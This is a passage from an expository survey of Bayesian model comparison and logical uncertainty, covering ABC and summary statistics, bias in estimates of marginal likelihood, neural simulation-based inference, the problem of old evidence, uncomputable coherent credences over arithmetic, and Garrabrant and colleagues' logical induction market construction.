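The remaining values approximate the posterior. To compare models, the researcher also draws a model at random at the start of each run, and each model's share of the remaining runs estimates its credence. Biologists used this method to argue that the western corn rootworm, a crop pest, had invaded Europe from North America at least three separate times.

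Complete datasets almost never match, so researchers compare a few summary statistics instead, such as averages and measures of genetic variety. A statistic is sufficient for a model if it keeps all the information in the data about that model's unknown quantities. Few realistic models have a short sufficient statistic, and Robert and colleagues show that comparisons between models can fail even when one exists.

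Their simplest example is a list of counts that came from either a Poisson or a geometric distribution. Under either distribution, the total of the counts is sufficient for estimating the mean. But if the mean is 1, Poisson counts have a variance of 1 and geometric counts have a variance of 2. With a thousand Poisson counts, the full data would typically favour the Poisson model by around $10^{35}$ to 1. The total contains no information about the variance, so a comparison based on it settles at odds of about 1.5 to 1 for the Poisson model, whichever model produced the counts and however many there are.

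The general rule concerns the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. Write $y$ for the full data and $\eta$ for a summary that is sufficient for both models. The true Bayes factor is then

$$B_{12}(y) = \frac{g_1(y)}{g_2(y)}\,B_{12}^{\eta}(y)$$

where $B_{12}^{\eta}$ is the Bayes factor from the summary alone, and $g_i(y)$ is the probability under model $i$ of the full data once the summary is given. ABC discards the ratio $g_1/g_2$, which can grow without limit as data accumulate. More simulations bring the ABC answer closer to $B_{12}^{\eta}$, but no amount of computing recovers the missing ratio.

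Robert and colleagues then measured the effect on simulated genetic data, comparing ABC with a slower method that approximates the likelihood itself. In one experiment, the methods had to determine which of two populations a third had split off from. They chose the same scenario for nearly all of 100 datasets when ABC used 24 summary statistics, but disagreed on 12% when it used 15. In a more complicated experiment, where the third population might have been a mixture of the other two, they disagreed on 26%. But ABC chose correctly every time when the researchers increased the data to 50 genetic markers and 100 individuals per population.

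Marin, Pillai and colleagues (2011), in *Relevant statistics for Bayesian model choice*, worked out when a Bayes factor computed from summaries of the data identifies the true model. As data accumulate, summaries such as averages converge to fixed values. If only the true model can reproduce those values, the Bayes factor converges on that model under fairly mild technical conditions. If both models can reproduce them, the result depends on each model's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its unknowns can change the summaries. The Bayes factor then favours the model with the smaller dimension, whether or not it is true. If the dimensions are equal, the Bayes factor never becomes decisive.

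For example, the normal and Laplace distributions can have the same mean, median and variance, so these three summaries can't distinguish them. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of observations from their median, can. It is about 0.67 for a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and 0.49 for the matching Laplace distribution. Researchers can check in advance whether summaries distinguish two models by simulating from both and comparing the average summaries. In theory, the exact posterior probabilities of the models would be a perfect summary. As *Likelihood-free Model Choice* (2015) notes, anyone who needs ABC can't compute these probabilities, but approximations to them can serve as the summaries for a second round.

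### Why a noisy estimate is usually too low on a log scale

When a model's likelihood can be computed but it has too many unknown quantities to integrate over exactly, a more direct approach is to draw random values of the unknowns from the prior, compute the likelihood for each and take the average. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true marginal likelihood. But its logarithm is too low on average, because an overestimate raises the logarithm by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it.

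Suppose a model fits the data well only if one parameter lies in a narrow range that contains 1% of the prior probability. The likelihood is $e^{-50}$ inside the range and $e^{-60}$ outside it, so the true log marginal likelihood is about −54.6. If we estimate it using ten random draws from the prior, there is a 90% chance that none lands in the range, and the estimate is then −60. In most other cases one draw lands in the range, and the estimate is −52.3. The estimate averages about −59.3, nearly 5 too low. A rival model that fits moderately well for all parameter values has almost no such error. If its log marginal likelihood were −57, it would usually look about 20 times better supported than the first model, although the data actually favour the first model by a factor of about 11.

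For small errors, the average shortfall is about half the estimate's relative variance, which is its variance divided by the square of the true value. Models with many finely tuned unknowns tend to have the noisiest estimates, so their evidence tends to be understated the most. Some methods err in the other direction. The harmonic mean estimator averages the reciprocals of the likelihoods of posterior draws, which gives an unbiased estimate of $1/p(x)$. Inverting that estimate and taking the logarithm therefore tends to overstate the log evidence, and the estimator's variance can be enormous. Comparing one model's harmonic mean estimate with another's lower bound would combine two errors in opposite directions.

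Two estimates with opposite biases can bracket a model's marginal likelihood. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, start with samplers that move gradually from the prior to the posterior, which give a noisy lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Running the same samplers backwards from an exact posterior sample gives a noisy upper bound, and the true value very probably lies between the two. Exact posterior samples are normally unavailable, but if the researcher generated the data from the model, the values used to generate them are such a sample. The method can therefore measure an estimator's error on simulated data for each model. Grosse and colleagues used it to test existing estimators on a clustering model and two others.

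### Repairs and their costs

Extra samples tighten the variational bound. The tighter bound uses $k$ draws from $q$ instead of one, and averages the ratio $p(x,z)/q(z)$ over them before taking the logarithm. Its expected value never falls as $k$ rises, and under mild conditions it approaches the true log marginal likelihood. The number of draws needed depends on how rarely they land in the region that contributes most to the marginal likelihood. In the example with the narrow range, using 1,000 draws instead of ten cut the average error from nearly 5 to about 0.05. But if a model has 20 unknowns and each must lie in the right tenth of its range, only one prior draw in $10^{20}$ is useful, and sampling from a good $q$ becomes essential. The hardest models therefore need far more computing time than the easy ones, and giving every model the same number of samples preserves the bias.

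A second repair avoids the logarithm. Markov chain Monte Carlo explores the unknowns by a random walk that, in the long run, visits each value in proportion to its posterior probability. At each step the computer proposes a move and accepts or rejects it by comparing likelihoods. If it can't compute them exactly, it can use unbiased estimates that are never negative, provided it keeps the estimate for the current position until it accepts a move. The long-run proportions are still exactly right, because the random numbers $u$ behind each estimate $\hat{p}(x \mid \theta, u)$ act as one more unknown. The walk visits each pair $(\theta, u)$ in proportion to $p(\theta)\,p(u)\,\hat{p}(x \mid \theta, u)$, and summing over $u$ replaces the estimate with its average, which is the true likelihood.

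The walk can also move between models, so that the share of time it spends at each model gives that model's credence without a penalty for noise. But when the estimate at the current position happens to be too high, the walk tends to reject moves away from it and can stay there for thousands of steps. In practice the estimates must be accurate to within a factor of about three, which again takes many more samples for the difficult models.

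Researchers can also check a procedure on simulated data. They pick a model from the prior, simulate a dataset from it, run the procedure, and repeat this hundreds of times. If the procedure is well calibrated, a model given a credence of 0.8 should be the true one about 80% of the time. The software used by Robert and colleagues includes a simpler check that counts how often the most probable model is wrong. This happened 20% of the time in their first genetic experiment, although part of that error comes from uninformative data and would remain with exact calculation. Good calibration is not enough, since a procedure that does not use the data and always returns the prior is perfectly calibrated. The simulated datasets also all come from the candidate models, whereas the real data may come from none of them.

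### Neural networks trained on simulations

That last limitation matters a great deal for newer methods, in which a neural network learns from simulated datasets and can then analyse real ones almost instantly. Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, train a separate network for each model to estimate the probability density of the datasets the model generates. Evaluating this density at the real data gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood without a formula for the likelihood.

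They first tested the method on 1,000 simulated epidemics in a population of 100. It found decisive evidence, meaning odds above 100 to 1, for the true model over each of three wrong ones in 40% to 50% of trials. A fourth wrong model, in which people can lose their immunity, was almost impossible to distinguish from the true model. Choosing the fitted model whose predictions most closely matched the data would have given a wrong model every time, and in 90% of trials it would have been one in which the risk of infection doesn't depend on how many people are infectious. Predictive error seems to favour models whose predictions vary little.

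Chatha and colleagues then compared seven explanations of a 1971 influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha, where 92 of 284 residents fell ill twice. The two best supported were that the virus mutated during the outbreak and that people could catch it again for a while before they developed lasting immunity. An earlier analysis by a different method had ranked mutation only in the middle. The networks could not handle 59 daily counts, so the researchers averaged them into 20 three-day figures. The ranking therefore depends on a summary of the data, as in ABC. A separate test for poorly fitting models did not reject even the model in which nobody can catch influenza twice.

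Model comparison can require such networks to handle data unlike any in their training sets, because at least some of the candidate models are normally wrong, and a wrong model's simulations may look nothing like the real data. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, a converged Markov chain gives the correct posterior for the assumed model even if that model is wrong, but a neural estimate may differ from that posterior and no longer correspond to any Bayesian update.

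*Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting errors. It compared networks that estimate the marginal likelihood directly, as Chatha and colleagues' do, with networks that first approximate the posterior of the unknown quantities. On artificial data that no candidate model fitted, the direct methods gave badly wrong Bayes factors, and the methods based on the posterior did much better. Chatha and colleagues do check each network by testing whether a classifier can tell its output from real simulations, but this covers only datasets that the model tends to produce.

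The posterior-based methods also had errors. Kucharský and colleagues applied them to the reaction times of 17 people in a word-recognition task and to air traffic from 15 countries, and compared the results with those of a slow but accurate sampling method. The neural estimates of the log marginal likelihood were too low. This is the variational gap again, because the methods average $\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)$ over draws from the network's approximate posterior.

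Their repair uses the identity that gave the bound. The ratio $p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$ should be the same for every $z$, so they trained the network on real data as well as simulations to reduce the variation in its version of this ratio. When the likelihood could be evaluated directly and the training included every real dataset, the estimates became almost exact. The improvement was smaller for datasets left out of this training. When a second network had to learn the likelihood, the benefit was inconsistent, and it disappeared in the reaction-time study. Researchers who can only simulate their models need this second network. If every candidate fits their data poorly, the ranking may depend mainly on how each network extrapolates beyond its training simulations.

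## Credence in a theory when its consequences are not yet known

Scientists often collect evidence long before anyone works out which theories predict it. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, was advancing slightly faster than the pull of the other planets could explain under Newton's theory of gravity. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that general relativity predicts an extra advance of 43 arcseconds a century. This calculation made him much more confident in the theory, although nobody had observed anything new.

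Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this gain. The philosopher Clark Glymour made the point in 1980, and Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, set out to answer it three years later. Write $T$ for general relativity and $E$ for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds. Einstein already knew $E$, so his credence in it was 1. His credence in $E$ given $T$ was therefore also 1, and Bayes' rule reduces to

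$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)} = \frac{1 \times P(T)}{1} = P(T)$$

Known evidence therefore does not change the credence in a new theory. This problem of old evidence affects some of the most famous arguments in science, because Copernicus argued from centuries of earlier astronomical observations and Newton argued from Kepler's laws.

A Bayesian can easily explain why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for general relativity, even though thinking about the orbit no longer makes physicists more confident in the theory. Someone who did not know about the orbit would become more confident on learning of it. But Einstein already knew about the orbit, so this does not explain why his own confidence rose in 1915.

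Garber explains this by saying that Einstein learned a fact about the theory, namely that it implies $E$. If Einstein had designed his equations to give 43 arcseconds, getting 43 out of them should not have impressed him. But he could not take the result for granted, because two years earlier he and his friend Michele Besso had done the calculation for a previous version of the theory and found only 18 arcseconds. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known the answer as soon as the equations were on paper, so it would have learned nothing from the calculation. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey calls the problem one of "new explanation of common knowledge".

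Some Bayesians reject this diagnosis. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that approaches like Garber's cannot work and that a straightforward classical solution exists. One classical approach uses the probability that each theory gives the evidence, ignoring that the reasoner already knows the evidence. The odds between two theories then change in the usual way, whether the evidence is old or new. This gives a sensible credence once someone has calculated these probabilities. Before that, general relativity's likelihood for Mercury's orbit is unknown, and the reasoner still needs a credence in the theory.

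### Coherence with what the reasoner has worked out

In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that a reasoner's credences need to cohere only with what the reasoner has worked out. He called a claim personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false. Before Einstein did the calculation, it was personally possible for him that general relativity implied some figure other than 43 arcseconds, although this was logically impossible. Credences must add up to 1 across the personal possibilities, and each new derivation removes some of those possibilities.

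Hacking also adapted the usual argument for coherence, in which a bookmaker offers an incoherent person bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. A bookmaker who knew every logical truth could exploit anyone who had not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. Hacking's bookmaker knows no more than the person placing the bets, so people are at fault only if they could have spotted the loss themselves.

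A reasoner who has derived a few of a theory's consequences can therefore respect those and remain uncertain about the others. But Hacking required almost nothing else of a reasoner. Under his theory, someone may know $A$, know that $A$ implies $B$, and still doubt $B$. Hacking allowed this because a person who followed up every such implication would be close to omniscient. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that his theory therefore leaves out the logical ability that ordinary people have. They cite the philosopher Ellery Eells, who noted that Hacking's test would count people as rational so long as they were unaware of their incoherence, however obvious it was.

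### Learning that a theory implies the evidence

Garber wanted reasoners to learn logical facts by the same rule they use to learn from observations. He first considered a looser approach, in which a reasoner who discovers that $T$ implies $E$ sets $P(E \mid T)$ to 1 and then adjusts the other credences until they are coherent again. But many adjustments would restore coherence, and they can raise, lower or preserve the credence in $T$. In Mercury's case the approach changes nothing, because $P(E \mid T)$ was already 1.

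A coherent reasoner should already be certain that $T$ implies $E$, which makes it hard to treat the implication as something to learn. Garber avoids this problem by using a small language that contains only the sentences relevant to the problem at hand. He compares it to a pocket calculator, as opposed to a robot scientist that could express everything in science. The language contains $T$, $E$ and a third sentence $X$, which stands for "$T$ implies $E$" but has no internal structure. A possible world is then any assignment of true or false to the three sentences. Because $X$ is false in some of these worlds, a coherent reasoner can give it any credence from 0 to 1.

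Garber adds one rule so that $X$ behaves like an implication:

$$P(T \wedge X \wedge E) = P(T \wedge X)$$

A reasoner who is sure of $T$ and $X$ must therefore be sure of $E$, and one who learns $X$ and then finds that $E$ is false must give up $T$. Garber proves that the rule does not require logical omniscience. Even in a language with infinitely many sentences, a coherent reasoner who obeys the rule can be uncertain about every claim of the form "$A$ implies $B$", except where $A$ is a tautology and $B$ a contradiction.

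Suppose three reasoners are certain of $E$, and each has a credence of 0.2 in $T$ and 0.25 in $X$. They differ only in how they divide their credence among the four remaining possibilities.

| | First reasoner | Second reasoner | Third reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ is true and implies $E$ | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| $T$ is true but does not imply $E$ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| $T$ is false but implies $E$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
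| $T$ is false and does not imply $E$ | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Credence in $T$ after learning $X$** | **0.60** | **0.20** | **0.08** |

When they learn $X$, the reasoners drop the second and fourth possibilities and scale up the others. The first reasoner's credence in $T$ becomes 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. This reasoner thought $X$ six times as probable if $T$ was true as if $T$ was false, on the grounds that a false theory would be unlikely to produce 43 arcseconds by luck. The second possibility allows for a true theory that can explain the orbit only in combination with something else, such as unseen matter near the Sun.

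The first reasoner behaves as Einstein did, but the other two are just as coherent. They also obey Garber's extra rule, which has no effect when $E$ is already certain. Garber therefore shows that a derivation can raise a reasoner's credence, but not that it should. Later philosophers, including Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, have proposed further conditions under which the credence must rise. Howson finds serious difficulties in their proposal too.

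Garber's method does not lower the credence in a theory just because nobody has finished a calculation. If the first reasoner learned that $T$ does not imply $E$, the credence in $T$ would fall to 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07. The original credence of 0.2 is the average of 0.6 and 0.07, weighted by the reasoner's credence in each result. Until the reasoner learns the result, the credence should stay at 0.2, however long the calculation takes.

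The number of credences a reasoner needs grows quickly with the number of unknown consequences. If a theory has ten consequences that nobody has derived, there are 1,024 combinations of results, and the reasoner needs a joint credence for each. Reasoning about the intricate blueprint for dropping balls required joint probabilities of this kind. Garber's language allows for them, but he gives no method for choosing them.

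Skipper and Bjerring raise another of Eells's objections. Garber's language contains every sentence that can be built from its basic sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and the reasoner must be certain of every tautology among them, so the reasoner is still omniscient about part of logic. With 30 basic sentences, there are over a billion possible worlds to check. Skipper and Bjerring add that people miss logical consequences because they have limited time and memory, which a smaller vocabulary does not represent.

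### Limits on the reasoner's proofs

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the logician Haim Gaifman tied the choice of sentences more closely to the reasoner's resources. His reasoner assigns credences to a finite stock of sentences and has to respect only the implications that can be proved using sentences in that stock. For example, someone wondering whether a large number is prime might include the results of a few trial divisions and leave out most of arithmetic. Adding a sentence can make more proofs available and so force the reasoner to revise earlier credences.

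This approach suits a physicist halfway through a derivation, who can add each intermediate result to the stock of sentences. But the credences depend on which sentences the physicist includes. Two people with the same evidence and ability can include different sentences and reach different credences, and it is hard to say who chose better. They must also reason perfectly within the stock, which may itself be too much work.

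Skipper and Bjerring instead limit the number of steps a reasoner can take. They start from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's idea of adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. An impossible world is a description that may break the rules of logic, such as one in which the axioms of arithmetic are true but one of their theorems is false. A reasoner's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which that sentence is true. The reasoner can therefore believe a theory without believing its unknown consequences, by giving weight to impossible worlds in which the theory is true and the consequences are false.

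With no restrictions on these impossible worlds, the reasoner may be completely illogical. But excluding every world that breaks an obvious rule, such as a world where "$A$ and $B$" is true but $A$ is false, would make the reasoner omniscient again. Every long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so a world that respects every obvious step also respects the whole proof, and no world would remain in which a theory is true but its consequences are false.

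Skipper and Bjerring leave the worlds unrestricted and describe how credences can change through reasoning. They fix a set of inference rules and a maximum number of steps, $n$, that the reasoner can take. If $B$ follows from $A$ within $n$ steps, a reasoner with credence $x$ in $A$ can reach a credence of at least $x$ in $B$, and can become certain of $B$ given $A$. For example, someone 70% confident of rain can become at least 70% confident of "rain or snow" in one step. If the shortest derivation of Mercury's orbit from general relativity took 500 steps, a reasoner limited to 100 could not complete it, even if each step was easy.

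The usual definition of conditional credence fails in this system because an impossible world may contain both $A$ and $B$ but not "$A$ and $B$". Skipper and Bjerring replace it with a sum over the worlds in which both sentences are true, and recover Bayes' theorem. They credit Francesco Berto and Mark Jago with a more serious objection, that the theory describes what reasoners can infer but not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that nobody should draw every available inference, because most are trivial and would clutter the mind.

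Their model also does not account for what happened in 1915. Reasoning adds sentences to worlds but leaves the weight of each world unchanged, so it can raise a credence but never lower one. Deriving $E$ from $T$ makes the reasoner certain of $E$ given $T$ but no more confident in $T$. $T$ also keeps its credence if the reasoner derives a consequence that observation has already contradicted. For derivations to count for or against a theory, the reasoner needs a rule such as Garber's in addition to a limit on steps.

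### Why nobody can compute coherent credences over arithmetic

One response to these difficulties is to keep full coherence as the standard and try to compute credences that meet it. Hilary Putnam, whose diagonal argument defeats any computable predictor, required such a theory to have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities accessible to the people who reason with them. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these conditions conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

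The language of arithmetic has symbols for the whole numbers, addition and multiplication, along with "for every number" and "there is a number". It can also express claims about computer programs, because a single number can encode everything a program does in a finite run. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define coherence for credences over such a language relative to a set of axioms. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Credences are coherent if they meet two requirements:

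1. If the axioms prove $\varphi$, then $P(\varphi) = 1$.
2. If the axioms prove that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are not both true, then $P(\varphi \vee \psi) = P(\varphi) + P(\psi)$.

Gaifman and Marc Snir had asked for more in 1982. They gave every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1, whether or not the axioms could prove it, so that only empirical claims were uncertain. Their probabilities also satisfy what logicians call the Gaifman condition:

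$$P(\forall x\,\psi(x)) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(\psi(0) \wedge \psi(1) \wedge \dots \wedge \psi(n))$$

Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that a law holds for every number is the limit of the probability that it passes the first $n$ checks, as $n$ grows. This lets a reasoner learn general laws from their instances. Without the condition, someone could have a credence of 0.3 in a law while their credence that it passes the first $n$ checks levels off at 0.5. Their credence in the law could then never exceed 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, however many checks it passed. The condition requires their credence in passing the checks to fall towards 0.3 instead, so their credence in the law approaches 1 as it keeps passing.

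Mercier and colleagues prove that no probability function of Gaifman and Snir's kind is arithmetically definable. A function is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic specifies its values to any required accuracy. Every computable function is definable, but so are many functions that no program can compute, such as the one that assigns 1 to programs that eventually halt and 0 to the rest. The result is therefore much stronger than a proof that the probabilities can't be computed.

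The proof uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one could, it could be used to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true, which is a contradiction. In Gaifman and Snir's system, a sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A formula that defined these probabilities would therefore pick out the true sentences as those with probability 1, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

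Gaifman and Snir knew of this problem and stated essentially the same result without a proof. They responded by requiring definable probabilities only for simple empirical sentences, such as "the 50th swan is white", and their combinations. Those probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that this gives up Putnam's first condition, because the accessible probabilities then cover almost none of the mathematics that made the language worth having.

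They also show that the Gaifman condition causes a problem even if only provable sentences start with a probability of 1. Consider the claim that some number has a property that a finite calculation can check. If the claim is true, it is provable from the axioms by an example, so its probability is 1. If it is false, each instance is refutable from the axioms, and the condition gives the claim a probability of 0. Repeating this argument for sentences with more and more quantifiers gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

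Dropping the Gaifman condition leaves coherence as Garrabrant and colleagues define it. Mercier and colleagues show that some coherent probability functions are computable in the limit. Their construction goes through all the sentences in order and adds each one to the axioms, or adds its negation if the collection so far refutes it. The finished collection settles every sentence, so every credence is 0 or 1. To allow for learning, they build several such collections from different assumptions about the observations and average the resulting credences.

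A credence is computable in the limit if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on it. This is only a partial success, because the reasoner never knows how close the latest guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also use results that hold only in the limit, but they often know how fast the errors shrink. Mercier and colleagues find no comparable guarantee for these credences, and conclude that for finite beings a near miss is no better than a complete failure.

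They also prove that no coherent probability function does better. In particular, no program can produce guesses that only rise towards such a function's value for every sentence, as the running totals for Solomonoff's mixture do. The probability of a sentence is 1 minus the probability of its negation, so rising guesses for the negation would give falling guesses for the sentence. A program could then compute each probability to any accuracy by waiting until the rising and falling guesses were close enough. With these probabilities, it could settle every sentence of arithmetic consistently, by choosing answers one at a time and keeping the probability of the whole set above zero. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

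Restricting the language helps only to a limited extent. Mercier and colleagues note that one can assign computable probabilities if every quantifier has a finite bound, as in "there is a number below a million such that". A physical theory's forecast for Thursday can be stated this way, since it concerns the output of a calculation with a fixed number of steps, but general laws usually have no such bound. Even for the forecast, a program that could compute the probability is of little use if it would finish long after Thursday.

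### Why coherence in the limit is too weak

Coherent credences could not represent uncertainty about a calculation, even if someone could supply them without any computation. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, coherent credences describe what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever, so a reasoner whose storm simulation is unfinished needs credences that are not yet coherent.

One compromise, which Abram Demski proposed in 2012, is a program that revises its credences in rounds and approaches coherence in the limit. But convergence alone doesn't restrict the credences in any particular round. Suppose a storm simulation would finish in round 1,000,000 and show the storm missing a city. A program could give "the storm hits the city" a credence of 0.99 in every earlier round and 0 from then on, and still become coherent in the limit.

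Demski also required every theorem with a proof of length $n$ or less to have credence 1 in round $n$. This does not help with the storm, because the reasoner needs a forecast before the proof is available, and the credence can still be anything until then.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, inductive coherence, under which credences must reflect some logical patterns before the proofs arrive. The main condition concerns lists of sentences that a program can write down quickly, meaning in polynomial time. Suppose the program produces three such lists, and for each $n$ the axioms prove that exactly one of the three sentences in position $n$ is true. If $M_n$ gives the credences in round $n$, then

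$$\lim_{n \to \infty}\left[M_n(\varphi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n)\right] = 1$$

The round and the position in the list increase together, so the reasoner cannot wait for each proof. The condition applies even if the shortest proofs lengthen faster than exponentially. Two further conditions require the credence in a contradiction to approach 0, and credences to converge along any quickly produced list in which each sentence implies the next.

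Under these conditions, if a fast program lists only theorems, the credence in the $n$th theorem in round $n$ approaches 1. If it instead lists pairs of equivalent sentences, the two credences in each pair become nearly equal. The credences also become coherent in the limit, because a list may repeat the same sentence forever.

The rule for equivalent sentences helps with the example of balls dropped through an intricate machine, if we consider a series of deterministic machines, each more complicated than the last. For the $n$th machine, "the first ball goes left" is equivalent to "the first $n$ balls all go left", provided that every ball starts from the same position. An inductively coherent reasoner eventually gives these two claims nearly the same credence, without tracing the machine. A reasoner who multiplied by 0.5 for each ball would keep getting this wrong. But the rule gives no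 bound on how long the inductively coherent reasoner takes, so it may make the same mistake on the first thousand machines.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that is inductively coherent. It draws random programs and reads their outputs as lists of mathematical claims. It adds each list to a growing collection unless it finds a contradiction, and its credence in a sentence is the chance that the sentence ends up in the collection. The guarantee is stated in terms of rounds and does not limit the time each round takes, which may grow exponentially or worse. The requirement can therefore be met in principle, but the algorithm is too slow for practical uses such as forecasting a storm.

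The requirement also doesn't cover statistical patterns. A reasoner can meet it without giving 10% credence to the $10^{100}$th digit of pi being a 7. A reasoner can also meet it without expecting errors about 10% of the time from a program that has failed on a tenth of its inputs, if there is no fast way to predict which inputs will fail. Garrabrant and other colleagues address such patterns in *Logical Induction*, with a criterion based on a market in mathematical claims.

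## Logical induction

Hacking's bookmaker could exploit people only by using what they already knew. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit the bookmaker's computing time. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices at which anyone may buy or sell bets on mathematical claims. The reasoner passes their test if no fast betting program can make unlimited money from those prices while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner can lose many bets on unfinished calculations and still pass.

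### Theorems, prices and traders

The market runs in days, and each day a theorem prover outputs the finite list of theorems it has found so far. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the deductive process and write $D_n$ for the list on day $n$. In their standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but one with a long proof may take an enormous number of days.

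On day $n$, the reasoner must set a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $\varphi$, including those the prover hasn't reached. A share in $\varphi$ is worth one dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a credence of 0.3. The reasoner must buy or sell any quantity of shares at the listed price.

A trader is a program that takes the number of the day and outputs orders to buy and sell shares. Each order's quantity is a formula that can use any price up to and including that day's. For example, one trader compares the price of $\varphi$ with the price of "not not $\varphi$", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one in proportion to the difference. The two sentences are equivalent, so this trader profits from any gap between their prices without using any information about what $\varphi$ means. A trader is efficiently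 computable if it outputs its orders for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$.

The quantities must vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no stable prices. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents, its shares are worth a dollar, so traders should buy. At 50 cents or above, the sentence is false, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its order instead changed continuously from buying to selling, the order would be zero at some price.

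### The logical induction criterion

Many shares are in sentences that the prover has not yet settled, so their value is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of assigning true or false to the sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. Each of these assignments gives a plausible value for the trader's cash and shares on day $n$. A trader exploits the market if the set of all its plausible values,

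$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(P)\right) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

is bounded below but not above. Here $T_i(P)$ is the trade made on day $i$, counting both the shares and the cash paid for them, and $W$ values the total. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A reasoner whose prices satisfy it is a logical inductor.

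Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes this theorem on day 10, the trader could have lost at most 4.50 dollars by day 9. From day 10 onwards, every share is worth a dollar under every plausible assignment, so each new purchase adds 50 cents of profit. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses are bounded.

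Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. The axioms may prove "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" without proving either $\varphi$ or $\psi$. A trader who buys ten shares in $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten in $\psi$ at 30 cents pays 5 dollars. Once the prover publishes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars under every plausible assignment.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

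Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm simulates the traders and sets each day's prices in four steps:

1. **List the traders.** Pair every program with every polynomial, and run each program on day $n$ for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows. A program that produces no valid orders in time makes no trades that day. This list includes every efficiently computable trader. The $k$th trader starts trading on day $k$.
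2. **Cap their losses.** For each whole number of dollars $b$, make a copy of each trader and scale down its orders so that it can never lose more than $b$ under any plausible assignment.
3. **Combine them.** Add up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The result is a single trader.
4. **Set the prices.** Find prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

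The fourth step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for $s$ sentences is a point in an $s$-dimensional cube. Write $T_V(\varphi)$ for the number of shares in $\varphi$ that the combined trader orders at prices $V$, with a negative number for a sale. The map adjusts each price by the size of the order:

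$$V(\varphi) \;\mapsto\; \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ V(\varphi) + T_V(\varphi))\bigr)$$

This map is continuous because the orders are, so it leaves some list of prices unchanged. If the trader buys shares in $\varphi$ at those prices, the price of $\varphi$ must be a dollar, since otherwise the map would raise it. If the trader sells, the price must be zero. Nobody can profit by paying a dollar for a share that is worth at most a dollar, or by giving shares away. The exact prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the trader's gain to $2^{-n}$ dollars. Over all the days, the combined trader gains at most a dollar.

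Suppose, for contradiction, that some efficiently computable trader exploited these prices. Its losses would be bounded, so a copy with a large enough budget would place the same orders and also gain without limit. The combined trader includes a fixed fraction of that copy's gains, and all the other copies together can cost it at most $\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$ dollars. The combined trader would therefore also gain without limit, which contradicts the fact that it never gains more than a dollar.

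### Betting on remote digits of pi

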